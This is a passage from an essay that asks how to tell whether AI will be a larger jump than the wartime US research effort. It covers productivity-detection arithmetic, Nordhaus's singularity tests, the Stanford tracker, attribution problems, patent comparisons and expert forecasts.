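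Ten years may seem a long time to wait, but annual productivity figures are noisy. A rough rule for the number of years needed to tell a real rise from chance is:

years ≈ (2 × usual yearly variation ÷ rise in growth)²

If growth usually varies by one percentage point from year to year, a rise of one point takes about four years to detect and a rise of 0.65 points takes nine or ten. A rise detected after four years would still have to continue before anyone could call it lasting.

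The patent thresholds are based on the wartime result for 1970, 25 years after the war ended, and 25 years from 2022 is 2047. Half the wartime effect seems a reasonable minimum for "comparable", but a third would be just as defensible.

Power is the hardest of the four to measure. The American monopoly on the bomb didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin. A country that used its lead in AI to force a comparable rival to back down would have done something the bomb did not. This could happen at any time, but a lead that opened now would not match the monopoly's four years until the end of 2030.

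In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years of progress happening in ten. At that pace, physicists would have gone from discovering fission to testing a bomb in about 200 days. Progress that fast would also count as a larger jump than the wartime research effort, but AI could surpass that effort with much slower progress.

### Nordhaus's tests for runaway growth

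In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for a jump on that scale. He defined a singularity as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. He argued that fast progress in computing isn't enough to cause one, because people also need food, buildings and other things that computers can't supply.

What matters in his model is how easily machines can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, and firms respond by using over 1 percent more of them relative to labour, the elasticity is above one. Machines then take a growing share of national income, and growth depends more and more on how fast they improve:

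output growth = capital's share × (improvement in machines + growth in their number) + labour's share × growth in labour

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and slower-improving inputs is above one, growth speeds up without limit because machines help to make more machines. If it is below one, machines' share shrinks and the slow inputs limit growth. Even in a favourable case, with machines improving by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth in Nordhaus's simulation exploded only after about 70 years.

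Nordhaus then looked for six signs of this process in American data. He published the finished article in 2021, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated three of his tests and added others.

| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's result, 2017 | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace labour easily (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous | Dropped, too hard to measure |
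| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Dropped, could move either way |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes, but over a century away | One strong and two mild |
| Official figures miss a surge in productivity | No | Dropped for now, no regular data |

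Nordhaus got his dates by extending existing trends. Capital's share of income had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and in his simulation growth passed 20 percent when that share reached 80 percent. At that rate, the share would rise from about 40 percent to 80 percent by around 2100. This method can't account for a technology that changes the trend, as AI's supporters expect AI to do.

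The Stanford researchers use a statistical rule instead. For each indicator, they fit a trend to data up to 2019, simulate how the series might have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level, and compare the latest year with the simulations. A result above 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95 percent counts as strong. In July, they rated six of the 12 indicators neutral, four mild and two strong. Interest rates were neutral in an earlier edition from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and are now mild. The researchers still saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

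Six of the 12 indicators rated mild or strong, more than the two or three expected by chance. But the indicators overlap, and the rule deliberately counts old trends that continue. Both strong ratings went to shares that were rising long before ChatGPT. The indicators that matter most for this comparison, growth in output and productivity, were neutral.

AI could fail all of Nordhaus's tests and still be a larger jump than the wartime effort, since postwar growth never came close to 20 percent a year either. His tests are useful mainly for checking the argument about automated research.

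### Was it AI?

If productivity growth does pass a threshold, somebody will still have to show that AI caused it. Economists already disagree about this. Ma (2026), *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who works on the Stanford tracker, said in February 2026 that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that a take-off had begun. The Washington think tank CSIS is unconvinced. Its *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that rising output drove the acceleration of the 1990s from its first year, while falling hours of work have driven the present one. That looks more like 2009, when companies cut staff during a recession.

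Both AI automation and ordinary cost-cutting can reduce hours, so the headline figure isn't enough to tell them apart.

Ma also quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who infers a large contribution from AI because output in information and communications technology rose while employment there fell. But this sector sells AI as well as using it. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary paper by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), puts software producers at about 6 percent of the economy outside farming, but at over 40 percent of the acceleration in total factor productivity growth since 2017. A boom in selling AI could raise productivity in those firms even if their customers gained little, so the productivity test in the table should also be run without them. Even then, when firms rent AI as a cloud service, statisticians record it as a running cost instead of an investment,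 which makes its spread harder to follow.

Economists can compare industries or countries that adopted AI at different times and check whether productivity rose first among the early adopters. This works badly if everyone adopts at once, and ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day. Early adopters may also have been growing faster already. If they take customers from slower rivals, the productivity gap between early and late adopters will overstate the gain to the economy.

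Research on young workers shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other work. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but records from individual firms showed no clear link between the fall and whether a firm had adopted AI, as Karger and colleagues recount. Without those records, the fall would have been attributed to AI, though something else may have affected those occupations at the same time.

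A firm can avoid much of this problem by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides which teams get AI. In early 2025 METR ran a similar trial with 16 experienced programmers, allowing AI on some of their tasks, chosen at random, and forbidding it on the rest. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it. The tools have improved greatly since, so the result is out of date, but it shows why people's own estimates aren't enough.

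Trials become harder to run as AI spreads, because employees without access can use it on their phones and some will refuse to work without it. A trial of a few weeks also can't capture the gains from reorganising a business, which took decades with electric motors. A better trial would choose some branches of a large company by lottery, give them AI and the money to redesign their work, and follow them for several years. It still wouldn't measure the effect on the company's competitors.

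**An AI version of the OSRD patent study.** Gross and Sampat's international comparison subtracts two kinds of unrelated change, one that affects a whole country and one that affects a whole field:

effect = (US growth in funded fields − US growth in other fields) − (the same difference abroad)

Suppose patenting in funded fields grows by 80 percent in the United States and 30 percent abroad, while other fields grow by 20 percent in both. The effect of the funding is (80 − 20) − (30 − 20), or 50 percentage points. For AI, researchers could instead compare fields where most of the work suits AI, as judged before 2022, with other fields. But foreign inventors use the same models, so if AI raised patenting in those fields by 80 percent everywhere, the formula would give zero even though AI had caused all of the extra growth.

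A country without access to frontier AI would provide a comparison group, but there are few good examples. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 for only about four weeks. American companies don't sell their models in China, but Chinese developers have models of their own. Comparing laboratories with more and less computing power may be more promising, if the well-equipped ones weren't already better.

The US Office of Scientific Research and Development left unusually good evidence because it recorded the inventions that came out of each contract, and its funding began suddenly and stopped when the war ended. No one keeps a list of inventions made with AI, and spending on AI hasn't stopped. AI can draft patent applications cheaply, so the number of patents could rise without any increase in useful invention. Researchers would need to count something harder to inflate, such as approved drugs or patents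 that companies pay to renew.

### What forecasters expect

Until such evidence exists, organised forecasts at least show what informed people expect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median overall forecast in each group was economic growth of 2.5 percent a year for 2025 to 2029. The median economist expected total factor productivity growth of 1.2 percent by 2030 and 1.5 percent by 2050. That growth has recently been 1 percent, so the forecasts imply rises of about 0.2 points by 2030 and 0.5 points by 2050, or roughly a third and three quarters of the computer boom's effect.

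They also considered a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, economists' median forecast for economic growth in the late 2040s was 3.5 percent a year, compared with 4.0 among superforecasters and 5.3 among AI specialists. The economists' productivity forecast rose to 2.5 percent, which would pass the threshold for "larger". But economists gave this scenario only a 14 percent chance, according to a summary of the same title by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

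The experts disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will become. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 percent. Better test scores alone are therefore unlikely to get the two sides to agree.

The institute also runs a standing panel of 339 experts. In its first survey, the median expert thought AI's impact by 2040 would match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity or the car, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Experts gave a 32 percent chance that it would at least match a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press. The institute asked the question again for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, so it can track whether opinions change. But the scale compares AI with single technologies, and the wartime research effort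 produced several.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann proof followed about a year later. One early success doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it suggests that the experts were too cautious about mathematics. It doesn't show that they were also too cautious about the economy.

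Investors seem to expect more than the economists do. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasts had this roughly doubling in 2026. In Wachter and Wachter's model (*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*), spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. But that sector is a small part of the economy, and investors' confidence can be misplaced, as it was in the railway boom of the 1840s.

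### Results that would count against each side

The clearest evidence against a large productivity jump would be wide use of AI with little gain in productivity. In mid-2025, Americans used AI for under 6 percent of their working hours, which was too little for that test. Only about 13 percent of working-age adults used generative AI every day, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

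The institute's panel expects AI to assist with 18 percent of working hours by 2030. If AI raised output in those hours by 15 percent, as it did for the customer-service workers, the total gain would be:

18% × 15% = 2.7%

A one-off gain of that size could easily get lost in ten years of national statistics, so flat productivity in 2030 would disappoint AI's supporters but not prove them wrong. They would find it much harder to explain productivity growth that stayed near 1 percent for the next five years while people used AI in half of all working hours. By 2037, AI will also have had as long as personal computers needed to raise productivity, and anyone still waiting for the gains would have to argue that AI is more like electricity, which took longer.

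Total factor productivity growth above 3 percent for three years in a row, with most of the gain outside technology companies and no fall in hours worked, would be strong evidence against the view that the wartime effort was larger. A recovery from a recession could produce one such year, but probably not three. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the rate to reach only 2 percent by 2030.

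Medicine offers a test of whether AI's success in mathematics extends to fields that need laboratories and patients. The most optimistic quarter of the panel expects AI-discovered drugs to account for half the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expects a tenth. A share near a tenth would suggest that experiments are still holding research back. A share near half would show that AI can speed up physical work as well, though sales don't show how many years earlier AI got the drugs to patients.

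New research on the 1940s could also change the answer. The threshold for AI would fall if historians found that most of OSRD's effect on patenting came from inventors who had merely moved, and it would rise if they found that the armed services' own laboratories had contributed as much as OSRD.
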